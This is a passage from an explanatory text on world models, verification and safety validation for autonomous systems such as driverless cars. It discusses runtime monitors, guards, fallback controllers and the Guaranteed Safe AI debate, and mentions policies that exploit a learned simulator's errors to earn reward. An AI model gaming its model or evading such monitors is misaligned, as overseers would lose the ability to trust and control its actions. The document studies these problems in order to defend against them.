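A reversal may do little harm, because the two policies may be almost equally good. The paper therefore also gives a limit on how far ahead a system can plan without a serious reversal. Suppose the L1 error is 0.01, and a reversal counts as serious when one policy is better by more than 1 unit in the model but worse by more than 1 unit in the real world. The limit is then about 15 steps. A discount factor of 0.9 is safe by this standard, but with 0.99 the system plans much too far ahead.

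The same paper shows that a wrong objective can cause any reversal in the ranking of policies that a wrong model can, and some that a wrong model can't. If rewards depend only on the action, and the system acts the same way in every state, its model of what happens next doesn't affect how policies rank. A wrong objective can still reverse the ranking, and improving the model won't correct it.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, trained robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their learned world model sometimes showed a successful grasp when the real grasp would have failed, so the policy could earn rewards for the model's mistakes. To limit this problem, they started some simulated attempts close to the critical moment, which left less time for errors to build up. Partway through training, they also collected new data with the improved policy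 and used it to update the world model.

They tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, with policies that had seen one demonstration per task:

| Training after the demonstration | Average success | Success on the long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| In an earlier learned model | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| With the safeguards in WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

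All three training methods had the same budget of 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks. Even the earlier learned model was more useful on average than using those attempts for direct practice, so imperfect models can improve a policy. But the earlier model brought no gain on the long tasks, where its errors had the most time to build up.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to score how unreliable each simulated sequence looks, and reduced the reward accordingly. This raised average success on three of LIBERO's task groups from 48.7 to 63.7 percent. Their version of WoVR, which left out the update to the world model, reached 60.9 percent. The original WoVR averaged about 81 percent on the same groups from a similar starting point, so the update may matter a great deal, though the two studies also differed in other ways. On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded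 in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the untrained policy. These differences are too small to be conclusive.

The more common precaution is pessimism, where the designer penalizes the system for entering states in which the model is uncertain. This can also stop the system from finding good actions that nobody has tried. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the model instead, by showing people two simulated sequences and asking which is more realistic. The wording matters because people asked which sequence is better may prefer an impossible one, such as a three-step route through a maze wall over a possible route that takes seven steps.

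They concentrated the comparisons on states where the model was uncertain, because exploitation is most likely there. After 1,600 comparisons, a model of a small maze predicted 97.2 percent of moves correctly, up from 87.6 percent. It reached 93.2 percent when they spread the comparisons evenly. But mazes are much simpler than streets, and a model of pedestrians can be badly wrong without producing anything that looks impossible.

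A planner doesn't always exploit its model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when a system used a learned model to plan how to swing up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests that the system avoided the problem because it planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

### Models that predict well and control badly

Model B was closer to the truth but led to the wrong decision. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) investigated how common this is. Engineers usually train a model to predict accurately, then use it for a different goal, earning rewards. Lambert and colleagues call this difference objective mismatch.

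One study compared accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. It measured accuracy by likelihood, the probability each model assigned to what actually happened next. On recordings of expert performance, models with a higher likelihood tended to yield more reward, though with many exceptions. On data from the full range of possible states, likelihood and reward had no clear relationship. In the cart task, reward also peaked at a very different point in training from accuracy, so a team that kept the most accurate version of the model could miss the one that gave the best control.

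A cart model can be deliberately altered to control badly without predicting worse. In one experiment, changing only the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its internal values, reduced its reward from 176 to 98 while its likelihood rose slightly. The two versions led to similar plans except at one moment, where a small change in the model had a large effect on the result. Such a harmful change is unlikely to occur by chance, but the experiment proves that a good likelihood doesn't guarantee good control.

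One reason a valid model can lead to bad decisions is that accuracy scores count every part of a prediction, whether or not it affects the decision. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts images but can't represent everything in them. Predicting the background reduces its average error more than predicting a small moving object does, so the model could score well but miss a pedestrian the system needs to avoid.

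One response is to train and judge models by the decisions they lead to. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many ways to do this. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data close to the best path, which helped when they had little data. But models trained too narrowly on that path did worse, because the controller sometimes strayed from it. The method also requires engineers to know the best path in advance.

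*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) goes further by training the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the reward the policy will earn. A separate network learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones. The model learns to make its transitions look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where they don't. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that better guarantees have to come from the training objective, because Lobel and Parr have shown that the bound on the error in evaluating a policy can't be tightened further.

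Judging a model by its decisions seems right when the system has one fixed task, but a model that passes may fail when the task changes. By this standard, Model A is better than Model B for the car. Suppose a light delivery robot then uses the same two models. A collision with it does less harm, so its designers set the penalty at 400. Braking is now right only if the probability exceeds 5/400, or 0.0125. The true probability is still 0.006, so the robot should drive on:

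| System | Collision penalty | Right action | Cost per thousand encounters with Model A | Cost per thousand encounters with Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | brake | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Delivery robot | 400 | drive on | 5,000 | 2,400 |

Model A makes the robot brake needlessly, while Model B leads it to the right decision. The true probability would have worked for both machines. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) raises a similar concern that fitting a model closely to one task can be tolerable while the task stays the same but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. Engineers therefore need to check both the model's decisions, which can show that it works for its present use, and its predictions, which help them judge whether it will suit another use.

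### Plans that fall short of the model

So far we have assumed that the system chooses the best policy according to its model. Real planners often can't, because there are too many possible sequences of actions to compare. If the planner settles for a policy up to η worse than the best one in the model, the possible loss in the real world rises from 2D to 2D + η. Even with a perfect model, for which D is zero, the loss can be as large as η. Dixon calls this policy risk and lists estimation error, implementation choices and constraints on the optimization among its causes.

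A planner can also fail by not looking far enough ahead. Suppose a car traveling at 50 km/h slows by 6 meters per second each second under hard braking. It needs about 16 meters to stop, but before braking it covers only about 14 meters in one second. If the planner runs the model just one second ahead, a collision with someone standing in the road won't appear in its plans until it is too late to stop, even though the model could have predicted the collision if run for longer.

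Planning further ahead fixes this, but it gives the model's errors more steps to build up and the planner more chances to exploit them. Still, the short horizon that probably helped Dream-MPC would be unsafe for this car, so designers need a horizon long enough for the task and a model that is accurate over it.

### What happened and what an action would cause

A model can also match every recording and still be wrong about the effect of an action. Suppose engineers have logs of 1,000 encounters between human drivers and pedestrians at the crossing. In 100 of them, the driver saw a sign that the pedestrian was about to move, perhaps a glance, and braked. Five of those pedestrians stepped out. In the other 900, the driver saw no such sign and drove on, and one pedestrian stepped out.

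| What the driver did | Encounters | Pedestrians who stepped out | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Drove on | 900 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6 | 0.006 |

If the car's cameras can't detect the glance, a model trained on these logs will predict a probability of 0.0011 that someone steps out when the car drives on. This is well below 0.005, so the car always drives on. If pedestrians behave the same way whatever the car does, the car will hit six people in a thousand encounters, because it also drives on in the hundred cases where a human driver would have braked.

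More logs from the same drivers would confirm the model, because it predicts those drivers correctly. But it would be wrong to treat the rate among drivers who chose to drive on as the rate that would follow if every car drove on. The pedestrian's glance influenced both what the driver did and what happened next, and the data don't include the glance. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

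Engineers can correct for the glance if they can record it. They could also ignore what the drivers did and use the overall rate of 0.006, but this works only if the car's behavior doesn't affect the pedestrian. If people are more likely to step out when they see a car slow down, engineers have to vary the car's behavior themselves and compare the results. They can safely have test cars brake at random when a driver would have continued, but the most dangerous action is driving on when a driver would have braked, and evidence about that has to come from a test track or a simulator.

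## How can decisions be checked against the model?

Once engineers have enough evidence to accept the car's model, they can check the car's decisions by calculation. They don't have to wait to see what real pedestrians do, because the model defines everything that can happen in it. As with any proof about an agent, the result holds only if the road behaves like the model. If it doesn't, the proof doesn't even show that a collision is unlikely.

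A proof also needs an exact property to establish. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Engineers usually need both, since a car that never leaves the garage satisfies "never hit a pedestrian" but not "eventually reach the destination".

### Checking choices against beliefs

Engineers can avoid modeling the road if they check only what the car does given what it believes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, do this for systems in which one program makes the main decisions and ordinary control software handles the steering and braking. The decision program is a "rational agent" with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Its beliefs are statements, such as "someone is in the road", that it either holds or doesn't, whereas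 beliefs elsewhere in this field are probabilities.

The usual safety property is □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". They describe this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula is stricter because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no belief either way about an object ahead would fit their description without satisfying the formula.

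Model checking can establish whether an agent's decisions satisfy a required property. A tool explores every possible run of a program and reports any run that breaks the property. Running the tool on the agent's actual code, where possible, avoids having to trust a separate description of it. The tool represents the outside world only through the agent's perceptions, and it tries every combination of them. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) explains that this is feasible because the agent rarely uses exact sensor values. The control software usually just alerts the agent when a value reaches a threshold.

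Suppose the car's agent receives three yes/no perceptions: whether someone is at the curb, whether someone is in the road, and whether the brakes are weak. That makes 8 combinations at each step and 512 over three steps. The agent follows the first of these rules that applies:

- If the brakes are weak, slow to walking pace.
- If someone is in the road, stop.
- If someone is at the curb, slow down.
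- Otherwise, drive on.

The tool would report a run in which the brakes are weak and someone is in the road. The agent believes the person is there but keeps rolling toward them because the rule about brakes comes first. Road tests might never combine weak brakes with a person in the road. The engineers can swap the two rules and run the check again.

But if the camera misses the person, the agent never forms the belief, drives on, and still passes the check. Dennis and colleagues say that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. To prove anything about what happens on the road, engineers have to add assumptions, for instance that the sensors report anyone in the road while the car is still 25 meters away, and that the car stops within 22 meters of a command to brake. Dennis and colleagues want such assumptions to be explicit, because they are easy to overlook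 in a detailed simulation of the world. Once they are explicit, model validation can test each one.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the narrower guarantee by comparing it with how we judge people. We consider someone's behavior safe if they consider all the information they have and competently choose the safest option they can see. The approach also separates a system that knowingly chooses a dangerous option from one that chooses it because its picture of the world is wrong. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two speeding cars. One has the wrong speed limit, and the other believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Engineers can correct the first car's information, but for the second they have to decide whether the choice was acceptable. The paper defines a reliable system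 as one that makes good decisions in all situations, but leaves what makes a decision good outside its scope.

The method also needs a program with explicit beliefs. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no list of beliefs to check.

### Calculating what can follow from a policy

Reachability analysis checks an autonomous car's decisions together with the modeled world around it. Engineers start with all the states the car could be in, calculate all the states it could reach in the next step, and repeat. If none of these states is a collision, no collision is possible in the model.

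Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car traveling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second. The brakes respond after 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and then reduce the speed by 5.5 to 6.5 meters per second each second. In the best case, the car travels 1.4 meters before the brakes respond and 14.8 meters while braking, so it stops within 16.2 meters. In the worst case, these distances are 4.2 and 17.5 meters, so it needs 21.7 meters. The car is certain to stop in time if the pedestrian is 22 meters away, but it might hit her if she is 21 meters away. Random simulation could easily miss that possible collision. If all the values in these ranges are equally likely, only about 3 percent of stops are longer than 21 meters, so ten simulated stops would include no collision about three times in four.

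Computers often can't calculate the exact set of reachable states, so engineers use a simpler set that contains it. A safety proof based on the larger set is still sound, but the analysis may raise false alarms. For example, if two cars brake from 50 km/h and their braking rates depend only on how wet the road is, both brake equally and the gap between them doesn't shrink. An analysis that lets the two rates vary independently within the same range would assume that the car behind might need 2.7 meters more to stop than the car ahead, and would reject a gap that is safe.

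When engineers can't rule out a collision, they can calculate how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking does this for a Markov decision process with a fixed policy π. If x(s) is the probability of eventually reaching a collision from state s, then

x(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) x(s′)

where x is 1 for a collision and 0 once the car has passed or stopped safely. Suppose a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.006, and the camera then has three chances to detect her in time, with a 0.1 probability of missing her each time. Working backward, the probability of a collision is 0.1 before the last chance, 0.01 before the second and 0.001 before the first. Before she steps out, it is 0.006 × 0.001, or 6 in a million. Over 1,000 encounters, the car has a 0.6 percent chance of hitting someone, so it meets a requirement that this chance be at most 1 percent. Engineers can write such requirements in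 probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. A simulation would need about 170,000 encounters on average to produce a single collision.

The answer is exact for this model, but the model assumes that the camera's misses are independent. If a camera that has missed her once has a 50 percent chance of missing her again, the probability rises to 0.006 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 150 in a million. The chance of hitting someone over 1,000 encounters is then 14 percent. If engineers know only that the chance of a repeated miss is between 10 and 50 percent, they can have the tool use the worst value, 50 percent, and the car will fail the requirement.

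Both methods become impractical as the number of states grows. If each pedestrian could be in any of 100 positions, five pedestrians could be in 10 billion combinations of positions.

### A rule for following distance

A runtime monitor needs far less calculation because it checks only the action the car is about to take. Like the controller monitor that ModelPlex derives for the water tank, it allows the action if a formula holds and otherwise replaces it. A well-known formula for driving comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the company Mobileye that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a proof because they think engineers can use recorded data to check sensing but not planning, since other drivers react to what the car does.

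In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalize the legal duty of care, so that a car never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They start from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and being careful where visibility is limited. RSS doesn't guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car with others close on every side cannot stop one of them from hitting it.

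For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they work out the gap a car needs in the worst case. The car in front, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for, at rate b_max. The car behind, at speed v_r, takes time ρ to respond and might even be accelerating at rate a_max during that time. It then brakes at rate b_min or harder. The front car stops after

v_f²/(2b_max)

The rear car covers v_r ρ + ½a_max ρ² before it responds. By then, its speed is v_r + a_max ρ, so it needs another (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The safe gap is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

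d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Comparing where the cars stop is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front one slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 meters per second squared, and then brakes at 6. The front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 10.25 meters before it responds and 21²/12, or 36.75 meters, while braking, for a total of 47 meters. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 meters. The safe gap is the difference, 22 meters.

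The rule requires the rear car to respond in this way whenever the gap becomes smaller than d_min, and not to start moving from a standstill until the gap is safe again. A collision can't happen unless the gap first falls to d_min, and at that moment there is still just enough room to stop. The car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap falls to d_min. When several cars are nearby, the rear car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) sets out formal models and safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving toward each other. It treats the two situations separately because it assumes that a car must stop and change gear to switch between them.

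The proof depends on the value of b_max, which no driver can know for the car ahead:

| Hardest braking the rule allows for | Front car's stopping distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 meters | 22 meters |
| 10 m/s² | 20 meters | 27 meters |
| No limit | 0 meters | 47 meters |

If the rule allows for braking of up to 8 m/s² but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car may need 5 meters more than it has to stop, and hit the front car at about 28 km/h. Under RSS, the rear car would not be responsible because it responded properly, but the people in both cars could still be hurt. Allowing for braking of any strength would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what one driver may assume about another.

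### Does a guard make decisions the easy part?

Jha and colleagues cite RSS to support their view that conventional software can usually guard a system's actions, even when machine learning produced the plan. Finding a good route through traffic may require learning, but checking the gap to the car in front requires only arithmetic. But the check is only as accurate as the model's numbers. If the model places the front car 22 meters ahead when it is 19 meters ahead, the monitor can approve a gap that is up to 3 meters too short. Jha and colleagues therefore treat the model as the central problem.

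A monitor could avoid the problem by using its own sensors, as automatic emergency braking does. Jha and colleagues recommend such independent monitors for last-second hazards and for checking that the car is still operating in conditions it was designed for. But these monitors don't take the car's plan into account. If the car swings wide to pass a cyclist, a lane-keeping monitor might steer it back toward the cyclist.

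To judge a whole plan, a monitor has to look several steps ahead, so it needs a model about as detailed as the planner's. If conventional software could build such a model, the planner could use it too, but if building it takes machine learning, it needs the same validation as the planner's model. A second model would also be expensive and would probably get less development and testing than the main one. Jha and colleagues therefore prefer a monitor that shares the planner's model, or at least most of its sensors and software, and would concentrate on making that model accurate.

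An independent monitor can still be the better choice when the limit it enforces is simple. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a filter that allowed traffic only to a fixed list of addresses would probably have protected the three organizations, whether or not the Claude models were right about their surroundings.

The argument that conventional monitors can guard actions is convincing for limits that engineers can write as a formula, but an action can stay within such limits and still be a bad choice. Suppose a monitor at the unmarked crossing makes the car brake whenever someone is at the curb, because anyone there might step out. People waiting for a bus step out with probability 0.001, so braking for them gives a loss of 5 units, when driving on would give an expected loss of 1. Another monitor intervenes only after someone steps off the curb, so it lets the car drive on past people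 who want to cross. They step out with probability 0.011, so driving on gives an expected loss of 11 units, compared with 5 for braking. Each monitor enforces its rule perfectly, but neither compares the risk with the delay. A monitor would also let a car take the wrong exit or block an ambulance unless someone had written a rule against it.

A guard also needs something safe to do instead of the action it rejects. Under RSS this is braking, which works because the rule already requires the car to leave enough room. Braking hard is less safe if a truck is following closely, and an aircraft can't stop in midair. A trading program that stops trading can still lose money on what it holds as prices change. Engineers therefore also need a good model to predict what the fallback will lead to. The guard must act while the fallback still works, which may be well before anything looks dangerous.

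### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of proof to AI systems with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence. They argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for such systems, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions change after deployment. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it violates it. The AI can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check the AI or its outputs.

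They rank ways of building each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics |
| Safety specification | People judge by intuition | Hand-written rules for a few properties | A complete description of everything people want in every context |
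| Verifier | Informal tests | A search that measures how much it has not yet covered | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They would also let one system mix levels, for example by using a stronger model of its own machinery than of its dealings with people. Their scale has one more level above the most ambitious world model in the table. At that level, no world model is necessary because the proof holds in every possible world.

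For a driverless car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules. The world model would cover the car's own parts, other road users, the weather and people's preferences. Runtime monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and if they didn't, a backup system would take over. The backup would guarantee less but also assume less about the surroundings.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how reliable the model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe in the model for n steps, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

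(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90 percent after 100 steps and 37 percent after 1,000. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. To be 99.9 percent sure of a safe hour, engineers would need an ε of about 3 in 100 million. The proof doesn't provide ε, so they would have to get it from model validation.

Writing such models and proofs by hand takes a lot of expert work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of it, for example by writing models as readable programs and searching for proofs. People could trust a long proof without understanding it, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, but no such short program can check whether a world model is accurate.

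### People and open environments

Critics mainly target this gap. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather have researchers identify and examine specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is extremely skeptical that proofs will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He points out, for example, that engineers could verify that the Perseverance lander's software would run correctly, but this did not guarantee a safe landing on Mars.

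*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proposal's side, accepts that the guarantees are about a model. It argues that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its predictions are true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a machine won't overheat at 60. A simplified model may also be good enough for the task. For Google DeepMind's table tennis robot, the hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber on the bat. Its engineers approximated the rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could still beat most people. Nobody had certified how large the approximation error could be, but the reply suggests that a monitor could detect deviations and switch to a backup.

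Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and easy to understand. They propose instead to specify a set of possible behaviors, without assigning probabilities, and to require that the proof hold for every one. RSS already does this for braking by assuming the car ahead may brake at any rate up to b_max.

At the crossing, this approach would slow traffic greatly. Suppose a pedestrian stands a meter from the car's path and may step out at any moment at 1.5 meters per second, reaching it in 0.67 seconds. When she moves, the car must be either far enough away to stop or close enough to pass before she gets there. At 50 km/h, it covers only 9.3 meters in 0.67 seconds but may need 21.7 meters to stop. If it is 15 meters away when she moves, neither option is certain to work. To guarantee that one always will, the car would have to slow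 to about 14 km/h with the same brakes, even ignoring its length. If engineers leave sudden steps out of the set, the car can go faster, but the proof then doesn't apply to a person who takes one. A child on a scooter, moving faster than 1.5 meters per second, is outside the set in either case.

Dickson and others also object that nobody can list everything that might happen in an open environment. The reply quotes a comment that a proof of safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty, which is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to state assumptions, but stating an assumption doesn't make it true. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans,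 it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. That doesn't quite follow, because an AI might succeed by adjusting its plan as it goes, without an accurate long-range forecast. Even if it had an accurate model, people might not be able to read or audit it.

Another objection is that proofs will be practical only over short periods. The reply answers this with a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more cautious one can take over. Engineers then only have to check, a step or two ahead, that the system will still be in a state from which the simpler controller can recover, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe forever.

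For example, suppose a delivery robot is 3 meters from the top of a staircase, moving at 1 meter per second. It makes a decision every second, and its backup controller can brake at 0.5 meters per second squared, so it needs 1 meter to stop from its current speed. If the robot keeps its speed for another second, it will have 2 meters left and need 1 to stop, so the check allows this. If it accelerates steadily to 2 meters per second over that second, it will have 1.5 meters left and need 4 to stop, so the backup controller takes over. The robot can keep operating this way with checks that look only one second ahead. But the design works only because the robot has a safe state to return to and the staircase is in its model.

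According to the reply, the framework works best where the science is well understood and small differences don't quickly grow into large ones, as in managing electrical grids or supply chains. The reply concedes that it is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, as the example of the pedestrian at the crossing does.

Work published in 2026 still presents much of this as a goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn both a predictive model and a symbolic version of it that engineers can use for proofs. It cites early successes with parts of this, such as learned models whose simplification error engineers can measure and methods that guarantee a new policy is a safe improvement. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions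 alone don't show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter when the system evaluates its options, carries out an action or learns from the result. Yu is still trying to identify which measurements would connect a model's behavior in tests with safety in operation. The learned simulators that developers now use to test robots and cars are mostly networks that nobody can inspect, the weakest kind of world model in the table.

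## How are rare bad decisions found and counted?

When a model is too large or too opaque for a proof, engineers can run the system in a simulator, vary the conditions and look for bad decisions. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this safety validation in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They treat the system as a black box. Testers choose the conditions and observe the outcome without needing to know how the system reached its decision, so the approach also works for large neural networks, which are generally too big for proofs.

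A disturbance is anything the testers vary, such as an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's sudden step. A sequence of disturbances x produces a sequence of states f(x), and p(x) is the likelihood of x in real operation. Given a safety property ψ, such as "the car never hits a pedestrian", Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
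- Most-likely failure analysis: among all such x, find the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: find the total probability of all such x.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking toward the road, and the car averages four camera readings to estimate how far she is from its path. The errors in the readings are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters. If the average places her at least 0.6 meters farther away than she is, the car brakes too late and hits her. Four readings that are each 2 meters too long would complete the first task. The answer to the third is a collision probability of about 32 in a million, because the average has a standard deviation of 0.15 meters, which makes an error of 0.6 meters four standard deviations. Real simulators don't come with such a formula, but here we can use it to check each method against the right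 answer.

### Why plain sampling is slow

The simplest method, Monte Carlo sampling, is to draw disturbances at random from p(x), run the simulator many times and count the failures. In this example, a collision would occur about once in 32,000 runs. The typical error of the estimate, as a share of the true probability P, is roughly

1/√(N × P)

where N is the number of runs. N × P is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 collisions, or 3.2 million runs. At ten seconds per run, that would take one computer a year.

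Testers need fewer runs if they only want to show that failures are rarer than some limit. If each trial fails with probability λ, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or about e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the car hits fewer than 6 pedestrians per million encounters, they would need 500,000 encounters without a collision.

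Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to test drives by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The number of miles without a death needed to show that driverless cars are no worse is

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required 275 million miles. The test allows no deaths, so even a good car would probably fail it. Driverless cars that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would still have a 78 percent chance of at least one death over that distance. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

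Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. At human drivers' death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

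### What driverless cars have shown on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The miles came from carrying passengers, so this evidence could not have justified putting the cars on the road. Waymo describes it as retrospective and says it uses other methods to decide when its cars are ready.

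Waymo compares its crash count with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below are approximate counts calculated from its published percentages.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
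| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Head-on, with an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | not significant |
| Secondary crash, with an airbag deployed | 30 | 19 | not significant |

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the US road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32 percent are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, still above Waymo's 0.67.

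The evidence that these cars have fewer injury crashes on city streets is therefore strong. The evidence is also good for serious-injury crashes, although there were only three. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction in those crashes could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo groups them with serious injuries in this comparison, and human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance at the 2013 national rate. Even with no deaths, the distance would be just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles. Data for single cities can also be sparse. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and an equally safe fleet would have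 none about 15 percent of the time.

An independent study that counted a broader set of crashes found a smaller advantage for Waymo. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes, but cover a different period and type of crash.

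These results don't automatically apply elsewhere. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The rule of 3/n also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which can't be quite true of a fleet that expands to new cities and updates its software. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a check on optimism. A developer's claim that fails even when every past mile counts in full can't be justified when some of those miles are out of date. The post also mentions later work on how much the driving adds to what developers could already claim from other evidence.

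Crash counts measure the whole system, from camera to brakes, so they can show that a car is safe enough but not whether its model or its decisions are responsible. Engineers who want to find a weakness before it hurts anyone have to look for it in a simulator.

### Searching for likely failures

Random sampling wastes nearly all its runs on uneventful encounters. A search can do better by using near misses. If one set of disturbances brings the car within 3 meters of the pedestrian and another brings it within half a meter, the second is a better starting point for the next attempt. Corso and colleagues express this as a cost c(x) that the search tries to minimize, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. When a rule is written in formal logic, the cost can measure how far the system is from breaking it.

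Minimizing distance alone can lead to absurd failures, for example a pedestrian who sprints into the side of a car. To find the most likely failure, testers can change the cost once the search has found a collision:

- if x causes no collision, the cost is c(x), so closer misses score better;
- if x causes a collision, the cost is −p(x), so likelier collisions score better.

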